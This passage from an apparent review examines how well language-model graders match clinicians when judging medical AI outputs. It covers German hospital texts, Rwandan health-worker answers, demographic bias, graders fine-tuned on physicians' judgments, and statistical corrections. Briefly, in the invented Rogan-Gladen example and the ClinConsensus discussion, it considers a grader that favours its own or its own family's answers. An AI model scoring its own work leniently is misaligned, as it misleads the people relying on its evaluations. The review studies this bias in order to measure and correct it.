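Reasoning in writing did not reliably help either. With the written rules, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had an average error of 1.30 points on report summaries, compared with 1.02 for the version without reasoning. On patient letters, the reasoning version raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the serious errors, compared with 90% for the version without reasoning.

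### Decisions that change when a grader replaces the experts

Agreement coefficients don't measure how many of a hospital's decisions would change. The Essen researchers counted these changes in a substitution analysis, replacing the panel's consensus verdict on each text with a grader's. For each format, they used a set-up that matched the experts well.

| Result | Grader | Share | 95% interval |
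|---|---|---|---|
| Rating category changed | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 57.2% | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Pairwise winner changed | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 41.7% | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Serious error missed | Qwen3-235B with rules | 10% | 5% to 18% |

These figures may be optimistic because the researchers chose the graders using the same texts. The same graders could do worse on new texts, as could other set-ups. On the other hand, a change from 4 to 5 counts as much in the first row as a change from 1 to 5. A single expert would also often differ from the panel by a point, so the 57.2% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for one clinician.

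The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. The table gives the average difference between gpt-oss-120b's scores and the experts', in points on the five-point scale. A dash means the audit gives no figure or did not use the criterion for those texts.

| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | +1.31 | – |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
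| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Cited | – | +0.49 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |
| Abstractive | – | −0.99 |

The grader rated the summaries as more succinct and less thorough than the experts did, which fits a preference for longer texts. Its generous accuracy scores are more dangerous, because they could lift an unreliable system above a hospital's pass mark.

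The grader rated succinctness too high on nearly all the report summaries, so subtracting about 1.3 points would remove most of that bias. But as with HealthBench scores, no single correction would work everywhere, because the grader's usefulness scores are too high on report summaries and too low on nursing summaries.

The pairwise winner changed in 23% of pairs when the question was which summary seemed human-written, and in 54% when it was which had more clinical utility. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 35 pairs, but a hospital would care more about clinical utility.

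### The price of catching 90% of serious errors

The Qwen3-235B set-up that caught the most serious errors in the patient letters also had the lowest agreement with the oncologists, at 0.52. The written rules seem to have made Qwen3-235B flag more sections overall, so it caught more errors but also flagged more sections that were fine.

The audit's figures allow a rough estimate of the grader's false alarms. If about 90 of the 710 sections were faulty and the grader caught 90% of them, an agreement of 0.52 implies that it also wrongly flagged about 200 sections. Fewer than three in ten of its flags would then have been correct.

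The type of text may have contributed. A letter for patients has to simplify the tumour board's report and add explanations that the report doesn't contain. In earlier work, Pakull and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably distinguish a safe simplification from a factual error.

Such a grader could still save work. On the same estimate, an oncologist who read only the flagged sections would read about 40% of the text and find about 90% of the serious errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the unflagged sections. If nobody reads them, about one in ten serious errors would reach a patient, and the interval extends to almost one in five.

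### Uses that remain defensible

The Essen researchers conclude that none of these graders should replace experts without supervision. They consider two narrower uses defensible. A developer could use a grader to compare versions of a model under fixed conditions, as long as the results also report the grader's known biases. A hospital could use one to pick out texts for clinicians to review first.

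The first use works only if the grader's bias affects all the versions about equally, which is less likely if one version's summaries are longer than the others'. The second use needs a person to also check at least a sample of the unflagged texts, because otherwise nobody would notice if the grader began to miss more errors.

They also advise hospitals to validate a grader in the format they will use. Their data only partly support this, because they used different texts for each format. The poor pairwise results may come from the format or from the difficulty of judging discharge summaries. Having graders score the same discharge summaries one at a time would help separate these two explanations.

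It is also unclear whether the graders would have done better in English, because the audit had no English texts for comparison. Good results are possible in German, at least on short answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, graded the German exam answers collected by Philipp and colleagues about as well as a typical physician, but each answer was only a word or a short term. *Who Judges the Judge?*, by Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, found that graders' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which model had written the answer. Those graders included two closed models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so using a closed model would not necessarily remove that problem.

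The researchers used compressed versions of some larger models to fit the hospital's hardware, and these may also have graded differently from the full versions. All the expert ratings came from one hospital, whose clinicians may share local views on what a good summary contains.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much the choice of raters can matter. One grader's scores for 1,600 news summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts' scores and 0.04 with five crowdworkers' scores. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the grader did. Clinicians at two hospitals would surely differ much less than experts and crowdworkers, but a second hospital would still need to compare the grader with some of its own clinicians before relying on the Essen figures.

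## Graders and clinicians in Rwanda, and bias against patient groups

The Essen audit covered only German texts. The Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, which also measured length bias, compared five graders with local doctors in English and Kinyarwanda. The best grader matched the doctors on only four of 11 criteria. All five missed demographic bias that the doctors found in some answers.

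### Five graders and six Rwandan doctors

The questions and the doctors' ratings came from an earlier project by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Community health workers, who provide basic care with limited training and equipment, recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses accepted 5,609 questions from 101 workers. Many of the questions were about malaria or mothers and newborns. GPT-4o, four other models, and local doctors and nurses then wrote answers.

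Six doctors from a district hospital rated the answers to 524 of the questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Nine cover general quality, such as medical accuracy, omissions and possible harm. The other two cover local context and demographic bias, meaning bias related to traits such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores that were more than a point apart.

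Williams and colleagues had five models, none from the GPT-4 generation, grade the same answers. The prompt contained the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to reward length. A grader counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Grader | Criteria matched | Overall strictness |
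|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Close to the doctors |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Much stricter |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Much more lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | More lenient |

The paper's discussion section gives GPT-5 one match instead of two. A panel that averaged all five graders' scores matched the doctors on one criterion. A panel with weights chosen to fit the doctors' scores matched them on five, but that figure is probably optimistic because the researchers tested the weights on the same scores.

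Language made less difference than the choice of grader. In Kinyarwanda, the average gap between grader and doctors widened by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. It narrowed by 0.13 points for GPT-OSS, and the result for Gemini was uncertain.

Claude, the most expensive of the model graders, cost about 12 cents per answer, while the doctors received $9.17. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of the doctors' rate. At Claude's price, it would cost about $1.8 million.

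### Why consistent graders can still be wrong

When a grader rescored the same answers, its kappa with its earlier scores averaged 0.90. The average kappa was 0.53 between two different graders, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.22 between a grader and a doctor. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated for each group as a whole, was slightly higher for the doctors (0.55) than for the graders (0.50), partly because Gemini was so lenient. The doctors' discussions had also brought their scores closer together.

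Repeating a measurement can reveal random error, but not an error that recurs every time. Virtually all the graders gave every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, so their scores were extremely consistent but could not distinguish a fair answer from an unfair one.

Agreement between different models doesn't prove that their grades are accurate either, because the models learn from similar data and can share the same gaps. In their governance review, Li and colleagues warn that ordinary agreement figures can't distinguish accurate grading from "shared ignorance". The graders in Rwanda agreed with each other much more than with the doctors. They may have shared a mistake or, as Williams and colleagues also suggest is possible, made a correct judgment that the doctors missed.

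Williams and colleagues report that the doctors favoured answers written by people, with an odds ratio of 2.65. Yet in the original project, the same doctors scored every model above the local clinicians on every criterion. The odds ratio presumably means that the doctors rated human answers more highly than the graders did, not that they preferred human answers to the models' answers. Some of that difference may come from the graders, since the human answers were short and several graders gave longer answers higher scores.

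### Judging an answer against local care

Suppose a village health worker asks about a feverish two-year-old whose malaria test is negative. One answer recommends a blood culture and an intravenous antibiotic. This might suit a hospital, but the village worker probably can't provide either. A more useful answer would list the danger signs to check, the treatment the worker is allowed to give, and when the child must go to a health centre.

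To prefer the second answer for the right reasons, a grader needs information about which drugs and tests the worker has, what national guidelines allow, where the worker can refer the child, and what that facility can treat. Without it, the grader can only compare the answer with general medical knowledge, which may assume a well-equipped hospital.

The graders in Rwanda received the rubric and examples but no Rwandan guidelines, while the doctors knew the local health system from their work. Williams and colleagues suggest adding guidelines, information about local diseases and examples with explanations to the prompt, but did not test this. Someone with local knowledge would have to select that material, as physicians did when they adapted HealthBench for Japan. Guidelines also don't cover every case, and many poorer countries lack a complete set.

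A Kenyan study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, suggests that local knowledge helps most with making answers relevant to the context and avoiding demographic or socio-economic bias. Local clinicians' answers had more than a 90% chance of a good rating only in these two areas, while models' answers reached that level in most areas.

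### Different graders, opposite conclusions

Researchers without access to clinicians sometimes compare graders with each other. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, using simulated questions about mental health. They varied the patient's gender, race, medical history and writing style, for example by making the message formal or short on detail. Three models wrote about 29,000 answers, and four models produced 684,000 evaluations. All the models were small, with at most about 13 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to GPT-4.

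Three of the graders said whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinic, or using medical resources such as a test or specialist. The table gives percent agreement for two of these questions, with kappa in brackets.

| Graders | Home management | Tests or specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31.1% (0.00) | 97.6% (0.00) |
| Llama and Qwen | 24.7% (0.00) | 96.2% (0.00) |
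| OLMo and Qwen | 79.0% (0.48) | 96.2% (0.38) |

On tests and specialists, Llama and OLMo had a kappa of zero despite high agreement, because both marked nearly every answer "no" and they disagreed on the exceptions. The average kappa across all comparisons was 0.118.

For hallucinations and omissions, Liu and colleagues compared only the average number each grader found per answer, and these averages differed. They report no kappa, so even graders with similar averages may have flagged different sentences. They also prompted graders to find the smallest omission that could cause even very slight harm, which probably encouraged graders to flag too many omissions.

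The choice of grader could reverse a finding. When OLMo graded Llama's answers to messages at an eighth-grade reading level, patients who gave little detail appeared to receive more advice to visit a clinic than those who gave a lot. With Qwen as the grader, they appeared to receive less. Both differences were statistically significant. Treatment advice did not differ significantly by gender or race. Other differences between groups appeared only with certain combinations of answering and grading models.

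Even without clinicians' labels, disagreement between two graders can prove that at least one is unreliable. Llama and OLMo gave the same verdict on clinic visits for only 16.4% of answers. On a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 83.6%, so at least one of them was wrong on 41.8% of answers or more. The figures don't show which one. Agreement can't prove that either grader is reliable, because both could be wrong on the same answer.

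Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing how well they agree. This would expose a result that depends on one unusual grader, but it would not have revealed the demographic bias that all five graders missed in Rwanda.

### Unfair answers that graders overlook

A grader can miss that an answer treats a patient unfairly. Its own score for an answer can also change with the patient described. The Rwandan study provides evidence of the first problem, using the doctors' ratings as the reference.

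Those ratings may have missed some bias. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had people assess answers by Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. One answer repeated the false belief that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged it.

Pfohl and colleagues' raters found more bias when the rubric defined six kinds, including stereotypes, inaccuracy for some groups and failure to challenge a prejudiced question. An earlier study of the same model used a single question about bias, as the Rwandan rubric did. More specific criteria might therefore help model graders too. But Pfohl and colleagues' raters judged only bias, so they may also have reported unrelated faults.

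Unfairness is often visible only when someone compares two answers. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested models on identical neurological symptoms from patients of different ages and genders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended emergency care to 97% of 25-year-old men and 7% of women the same age, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it to 67% and 7%. A grader that saw only the answer given to a woman might find the advice reasonable, with no way to know that a man would have received different advice.

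Pfohl and colleagues therefore also showed raters the answers to two questions that differed only in the patient's identity or circumstances. The raters judged whether the ideal answers should differ, whether the actual answers did, and whether there was bias. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of the pairs written by people, and equity experts in 18.3%.

Model graders may struggle even with pairs of answers to the male and female versions of a medical question. In *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications*, Pan (2025) had people assess such answers from GPT-4. The answers more often recommended supportive resources to women and emergency care to men. Language models' assessments of the answers differed from people's, particularly about errors and about which answer was more urgent.

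A grader that overlooks bias can distort research on fairness. *FairLens* (2026) uses a model grader to count biased responses about people in images, and reports average rates in healthcare of 7.0% for men and 6.1% for women. A grader that missed subtle bias would make both rates too low. If it missed more bias against women than against men, the true rate could be higher for women.

### Scores that change with the patient

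Nobody seems to have shown that a medical grader scores the same answer differently depending on the patient, but few have looked. Of the 49 studies in Li and colleagues' governance review, one tested for demographic bias and none tested whether graders took the patient's context into account. Liu and colleagues' design could not isolate this effect because the answers changed along with the patients.

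Some studies have varied the supposed author instead. In *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG*, GPT-4o Mini and three other models graded medical answers attributed to a female or a male doctor, and the grades did not differ significantly by gender. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a study of non-medical text, also found no consistent effect of the author's gender. However, the author's stated age and education changed verdicts. The graders' explanations almost never mentioned age, so reading them is not a reliable way to check for bias.

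Other studies had models assess patients directly. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, GPT-4's responses differed by race, ethnicity or gender on 23% of questions about patients, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. For example, given identical cases, it was more likely to rate Black men than several other groups as abusing the opioid Percocet.

Newer models did better on a similar task. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, the same pain cases with different patient identities. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models' pain ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point out of ten, but the results for opioid treatment were less precise. Neither study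 settles whether a model's scores are fair when it works as a grader, because a grader scores answers rather than patients.

#### A paired test for graders

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measures scoring bias by comparing the scores of texts that differ only in irrelevant features. For a medical grader, researchers can keep the candidate answer exactly the same and change only the patient in the question. For each answer *a*, the difference in score is

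$$d = s(q_B, a) - s(q_A, a)$$

where *q*_A and *q*_B are the same question from patients A and B, and *s* is the grader's score. If the grader is unbiased, the average of *d* over many answers should be close to zero.

For example, a man and a woman who take warfarin could each ask about ibuprofen and receive the same warning about bleeding. If the grader gives the answer 8 points for the man and 7 for the woman, *d* is −1. One result could be due to chance. If *d* typically varies by about one point, 400 pairs would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1 points.

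A clinician first has to confirm that changing the patient should not affect the score. Advice that is safe for a man may be dangerous for a pregnant woman, so a grader should sometimes score the same advice differently for different patients.

Young and Matthews's methods for testing pain ratings would also work here. They stated race and sex outright in some versions and implied them through names in others, because a model may respond more cautiously to an explicit label. They used two names per group to reduce the risk of mistaking the effect of one unusual name for a group effect. They also used the same random seed for both versions in a pair.

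They also measured how often a model changed its response to an identical prompt. This matters for graders too, because their scores can vary between runs. If swapping the patient changed 15% of scores and regrading the same text changed 13%, most of the changes could be noise, but a consistent shift against one group would still be evidence of bias.

A grader that ignored the patient would pass this test, but it would also miss an answer that gave a woman worse advice because of her sex. To test whether a grader catches this, researchers need answers that are known to be unfair. They could plant the unfairness, as Farrow and colleagues planted medical errors, for example by changing "go to hospital now" to "see your doctor this week" only in the woman's version. The grader would see both versions and have to identify the unjustified difference.

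## Graders trained on physicians' judgments

Most of the corrections so far changed the grader's prompt or combined several graders. Developers can also fine-tune the grader on examples of correct verdicts from physicians or, in a method called distillation, from a stronger language model. In four recent projects, training raised agreement with physicians, especially for small models, but it removed bias less reliably. In one project, the grader's errors depended even more on which model had written the answer after training than before.

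### Learning from deliberately damaged texts

MedVAL trains graders to check whether a medical text is faithful to its source, for example whether a radiology summary matches the full report. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) used no physician verdicts for training, but physicians helped define risk levels and graded the texts used for testing (*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*).

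There are four risk levels. A level 1 text carries no risk and needs no expert review. A level 2 text carries low risk, and review is optional. A level 3 text must be reviewed, and a level 4 text must be rewritten. Levels 1 and 2 count as safe, and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe.

In the first of three training steps, GPT-4o writes a damaged version of a clean text. The amount of damage, δ, is chosen at random from 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which correspond to the four risk levels. At the highest setting, GPT-4o is told to add errors that could lead to unsafe clinical decisions.

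Second, GPT-4o grades both versions on the same scale, and a filter measures how well the grades fit the intended damage:

$$M = 1 - \frac{v_c^2 + (v_d - \delta)^2 + (v_d - v_c - \delta)^2}{6}$$

Here *v*_c is the grade for the clean text and *v*_d is the grade for the damaged text. The pair is kept if *M* is at least 0.9. If GPT-4o was asked for high-risk errors (δ = 1) but grades the clean text 0 and the damaged text only 0.33, *M* is 0.85 and the pair is dropped.

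Third, the researchers fine-tune a model to reproduce GPT-4o's grades on the remaining pairs. They started with 2,000 examples from four tasks and kept 1,131.

The filter allows small disagreements. If GPT-4o was asked for moderate-risk errors but grades the result as low risk, *M* is 0.96 and the filter keeps the pair, labelled "low risk". That label may be right, because models don't always produce the errors they are asked for. If it is wrong, the new grader learns to pass a text that needed review.

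#### Results against physicians

Twelve physicians graded 840 test texts without being told that errors had been planted. The table compares each model's grades, before and after training, with the physicians' grades. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the four risk levels, and accuracy is the share of texts correctly called safe or unsafe.

| Model | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
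|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.128 | 0.429 | 47.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.259 | 0.465 | 66.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.428 | 0.527 | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.474 | 0.540 | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.587 | 84.6% | 84.3% |

The small models improved most, largely by learning to copy GPT-4o's grades. Qwen3-4B reached 0.511 when trained on all of GPT-4o's grades without the filter, and the filter added only another 0.016. Trained on its own filtered grades instead, it reached 0.433. The trained version still came close to an untrained GPT-4o, and a hospital can run a model of this size on its own computers.

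GPT-4o's gains at the separate risk levels were not statistically significant. On the safe-or-unsafe decision, training seems to have made it less likely to call a text unsafe, without making it more accurate. Aali and colleagues report that its sensitivity, which they define as the share of unsafe texts it caught, fell from 83.5% to 79.2%, while its specificity rose from 86.1% to 90.6%.

However, the two labels are probably reversed. Physicians rated 55.6% of the texts safe. If the trained GPT-4o had caught 79.2% of the unsafe texts and passed 90.6% of the safe ones, its accuracy would be 85.5%. The reported accuracy is 84.3%, which matches the result with the labels swapped, and the other models' figures also suggest a reversal. After training, GPT-4o therefore probably caught more unsafe texts (90.6%, up from 86.1%) but also wrongly flagged more safe ones (20.8%, up from 16.5%).

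#### New tasks

Three of the six test tasks were not used in training: simplifying the conclusions of radiology reports for patients, translating hospital summaries into Spanish, and turning doctor-patient conversations into notes. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.06 on all three. The other models were less consistent. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.427 to 0.386 on the Spanish translations, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.552 to 0.490 on the notes.

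The errors in the new tasks were produced with the same instructions as those in the training data. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026) warn in their documentation for *MedVAL-Bench* that some of the test errors are simulated, so a grader could have partly learned what planted errors look like. MEDEC, a separate test of finding errors in clinical notes, is a better check on this. GPT-4o's accuracy there rose from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%, so some of the improvement carried over, but both models still made many mistakes.

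### Training and prompting with the same examples

MedVAL does not show whether training works better than putting good examples in the prompt. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared the two using real physician scores. They trained Qwen3-32B to grade diagnoses, treatment decisions and consultation notes, and called the result PrecepTron. It is a set of specialised graders, one for each scoring rubric, each with its own adapter (a small set of weights added to the original model).

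The training data covered 2 to 46 cases per task, and the researchers tested the graders on other cases. A score counted as agreeing with the physicians' if the two differed by no more than one point on a five-point diagnosis scale, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics. Training raised agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, the same as between physicians. On another set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, it rose from 46% to 61%, compared with 67% between physicians.

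Prompting with the same data gave no consistent improvement. Adding five scored examples to the prompt lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Using a program to search for a better prompt lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. This is good evidence that training can improve agreement even when prompting does not, but the comparison used only Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might make better use of examples.

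Physicians gave many answers high scores, so Buckley and colleagues repeated the training examples with rarer scores to keep the grader from always predicting a common one. Without this step, raw agreement on consultation notes was similar, but kappa was 0.51 instead of 0.72. On emergency cases, raw agreement rose after training but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, even with the repeated examples.

Large models that weren't trained on physicians' judgments scored higher or lower than physicians depending on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the journal cases an average of 71% of the points, while physicians gave them 88%. On emergency cases, it gave 82% and physicians gave 78%. Because the offset changes with the task, a single correction for the whole model can't remove it, but training a separate adapter for each rubric can.

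The researchers also found no sign that the trained grader had simply learned to reward an AI writing style. To test this, they retrained it for the 19-point rubric using only answers written by people and compared its scores with the standard version's. They did not run a similar test for length bias, so closer agreement with physicians doesn't show that the grader ignores length.

### New models, familiar cases

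A grader tested on new cases may still have been trained on other answers by the same models. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark from researchers at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, gives each case 30 criteria that an answer either meets or fails. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a grader on 52,209 physician verdicts on answers by 12 models, then tested it on 82,500 verdicts on answers by 11 models that were not in the training data.

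Two separate groups of physicians had labelled the test answers. The table gives each grader's macro F1 against both.

| Grader | Physician group 1 | Physician group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups of physicians had an average macro F1 of 0.772 against each other across the 11 models, lower than the trained grader's macro F1 against either group. GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

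The grader was tested on answers from models that were not in its training data, but apparently not on new cases. Each group of physicians had labelled answers by 23 models to 250 cases, and the researchers split these answers into training and test sets by model. The grader had therefore probably seen how physicians applied many of the same criteria to other answers. It might do less well on a new case with its own criteria.

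Replacing GPT-5.1 with the trained Qwen grader also changed the ranking of the 11 models on the full benchmark. GPT-5.2 stayed first and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.79, but Qwen3.5 Plus entered the top three. The trained grader may have favoured a model from its own family, or it may have corrected a mistake by GPT-5.1. The physicians had labelled answers by all 11 models, so comparing each model's scores with the physicians' verdicts could help show which.

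GPT-5.1 remains the benchmark's main grader even though its agreement with physicians is weaker. The researchers wanted a grader that had not been trained on the benchmark's own labels, and they regard its strictness as a way to get conservative scores. Strictness is a reasonable way to avoid exaggerated claims about a model, but it doesn't make GPT-5.1's ranking more accurate.

### A trained grader that rejects short answers

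Belmadani and colleagues tested whether training could make a small grader's judgments depend less on which model wrote an answer. The grader, Phi-3.5-mini, decided whether an answer to a French medical question meant the same as a reference answer. Before training, it accepted 409 of the 500 test answers, while a physician accepted only 150.

The training set had 184 examples, 100 of them labelled by a clinician. The researchers added 42 incorrect examples by swapping answers between questions, and 42 correct ones by having GPT-4o paraphrase reference answers. They first fine-tuned the grader on the labels, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and penalised wrong ones.

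Training raised the grader's accuracy from 47.0% to 71.4%, but a grader that rejected every answer would have scored 70%, since the physician rejected 350 of the 500. The trained grader found 95 of the 150 correct answers, down from 147 before training. Its F1 for correct answers rose only from 0.526 to 0.571, a difference that was not statistically significant. The much larger Qwen3-Next-80B reached 77.6% accuracy without this training.

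Detailed results from Belmadani and colleagues suggest that training made the grader depend more on which model wrote the answer, although they conclude that it depended less. Each of five models answered the same 100 questions, and the table shows how many of its answers were accepted. The grader's counts follow from the precision and recall that the study reports for each model.

| Answer-writing model | Average length (characters) | Physician | Grader before training | Grader after training |
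|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37 | 94 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 99 | 46 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 98 | 50 |
| Llama 13B, medically trained | 121 | 29 | 68 | 11 |
| Qwen 4B, medically trained | 296 | 15 | 50 | 12 |

Before training, the grader was far too lenient with every model. After training, it was still too lenient with the three models that wrote long answers, but too strict with the two that wrote short ones. It accepted 69% to 81% of the correct answers from the first three, but only 31% of those from Llama and 40% of those from the medically trained Qwen.

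This matters most in comparisons between models. The physician accepted 37 of Qwen3-4B's answers and 29 of Llama's, a gap of 8. The gap was 26 with the untrained grader and 53 with the trained one. Training reduced the grader's average leniency but exaggerated the differences between models.

The pattern resembles length bias, but the answers also differed in content and style, so length may not be the cause. The training data may have contributed because it lacked variety: all the answers the clinician labelled came from one medically trained Qwen model. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 100 questions and one physician provided most of the labels, but the difference between 11 and 64 accepted answers is too large to dismiss as noise.

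### Inherited habits

A grader trained on physicians' scores also learns their mistakes. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of its physician raters. In one borderline case, it gave full marks to a diagnosis, possibly because the physician it was imitating was lenient. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, but because it had learned from physicians' scores in those same studies, this shows that it can apply their standard without showing whether the standard was right.

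The results of *ClinConsensus* may also reflect raters' habits. Training raised Qwen3-8B's macro F1 by 0.062 against the first group of physicians, most of whom were residents, and by 0.037 against the second group, which included no residents. One would expect a larger gain against the first group if most of the training labels came from it.

Combining several physicians' verdicts helps reduce the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't help with problems that most of them miss. For example, only one of Pfohl and colleagues' five physicians flagged an answer about skin thickness. A grader trained on their majority verdict would have learned to pass it.

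Distillation similarly passes on the teacher's weaknesses, and MedVAL's filter can hide some of them. If GPT-4o inserts a high-risk error and then misses it when grading, *M* is 0.67 and the filter drops the pair. This keeps a wrong label out of the training data, but it also leaves the new grader with fewer examples of the errors that GPT-4o tends to miss. Mild errors that GPT-4o misses can pass the filter and enter the training data labeled "no risk".

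Training against a known bias doesn't always remove it either, as Croxford and colleagues found when they tried to make Mixtral less generous.

### Checking again when the models change

The French results show why a trained grader needs to be rechecked whenever the models it grades change. If a hospital used that grader and replaced Qwen3-4B with the medically trained Llama, the reported share of correct answers would fall from 64% to 11%, but by the physician's verdicts it would fall from 37% to 29%. The hospital would probably reject the Llama, even though it was only slightly worse and much more concise.

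A trained grader's accuracy can also depend on what the answer-writing model was given. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to grade thousands of answers that GPT-5 had written after seeing only part of a case. According to PrecepTron's grades, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis among ten suggestions in 42% of the journal cases after reading about 40 words. The researchers looked at examples and argue that lenient grading can't fully explain this result. But PrecepTron was trained on physicians' scores of answers to complete cases, so the 42% would be more convincing if physicians also scored a sample of the answers to partial cases.

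Physicians should therefore grade some of each new model's answers, and the developer should compare their average score for that model with the grader's. Measuring overall agreement is not enough, because the French grader was most accurate on the two models it graded too strictly. The sample should also include new questions, because a grader that works on unfamiliar models may still depend on the questions being familiar.

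## Correcting scores with a sample graded by physicians

Training and prompting are meant to make each verdict more accurate. A developer who needs only a model's average score can instead have physicians grade a sample of the same answers and use their grades to correct the average. This can remove the bias from a grader that favors its own answers, or that consistently scores too high or too low, even if no one knows the cause. But if the grader errs often, physicians must grade nearly as many answers as they would without it, and they must grade a separate sample for each model being evaluated.

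### Working backwards from the error rates

Two figures describe a grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. With these terms, the earlier formula for a HealthBench grader's expected score gives the share of answers that the grader passes, or the observed rate:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \text{true rate})$$

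Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how they solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The denominator is zero if the grader passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, because its verdicts then carry no information.

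In an invented example, two models each answer 60% of medical questions correctly. One of them is also the grader, and it marks its own wrong answers as correct more often than it does the other model's.

| | Grader's own answers | Rival's answers |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Observed rate | 73% | 62% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 60% | 60% |
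| Corrected with the average error rates | 69% | 51% |

The correction works if it uses separate error rates for each model. Using the averages (0.925 and 0.70) for both models makes the comparison worse than no correction, because it divides the false gap of 11 points by 0.625, which widens it to about 18 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known correct answers. Based on those known answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

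| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave the wrong winner with high confidence. Using separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful, because the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The last method, explained below, identified the right winner but overestimated its lead.

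Fiedler recommends reporting this sum for each model, along with the difference between models. But a shared correction can distort the comparison even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the grader's error rates looked similar for both, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

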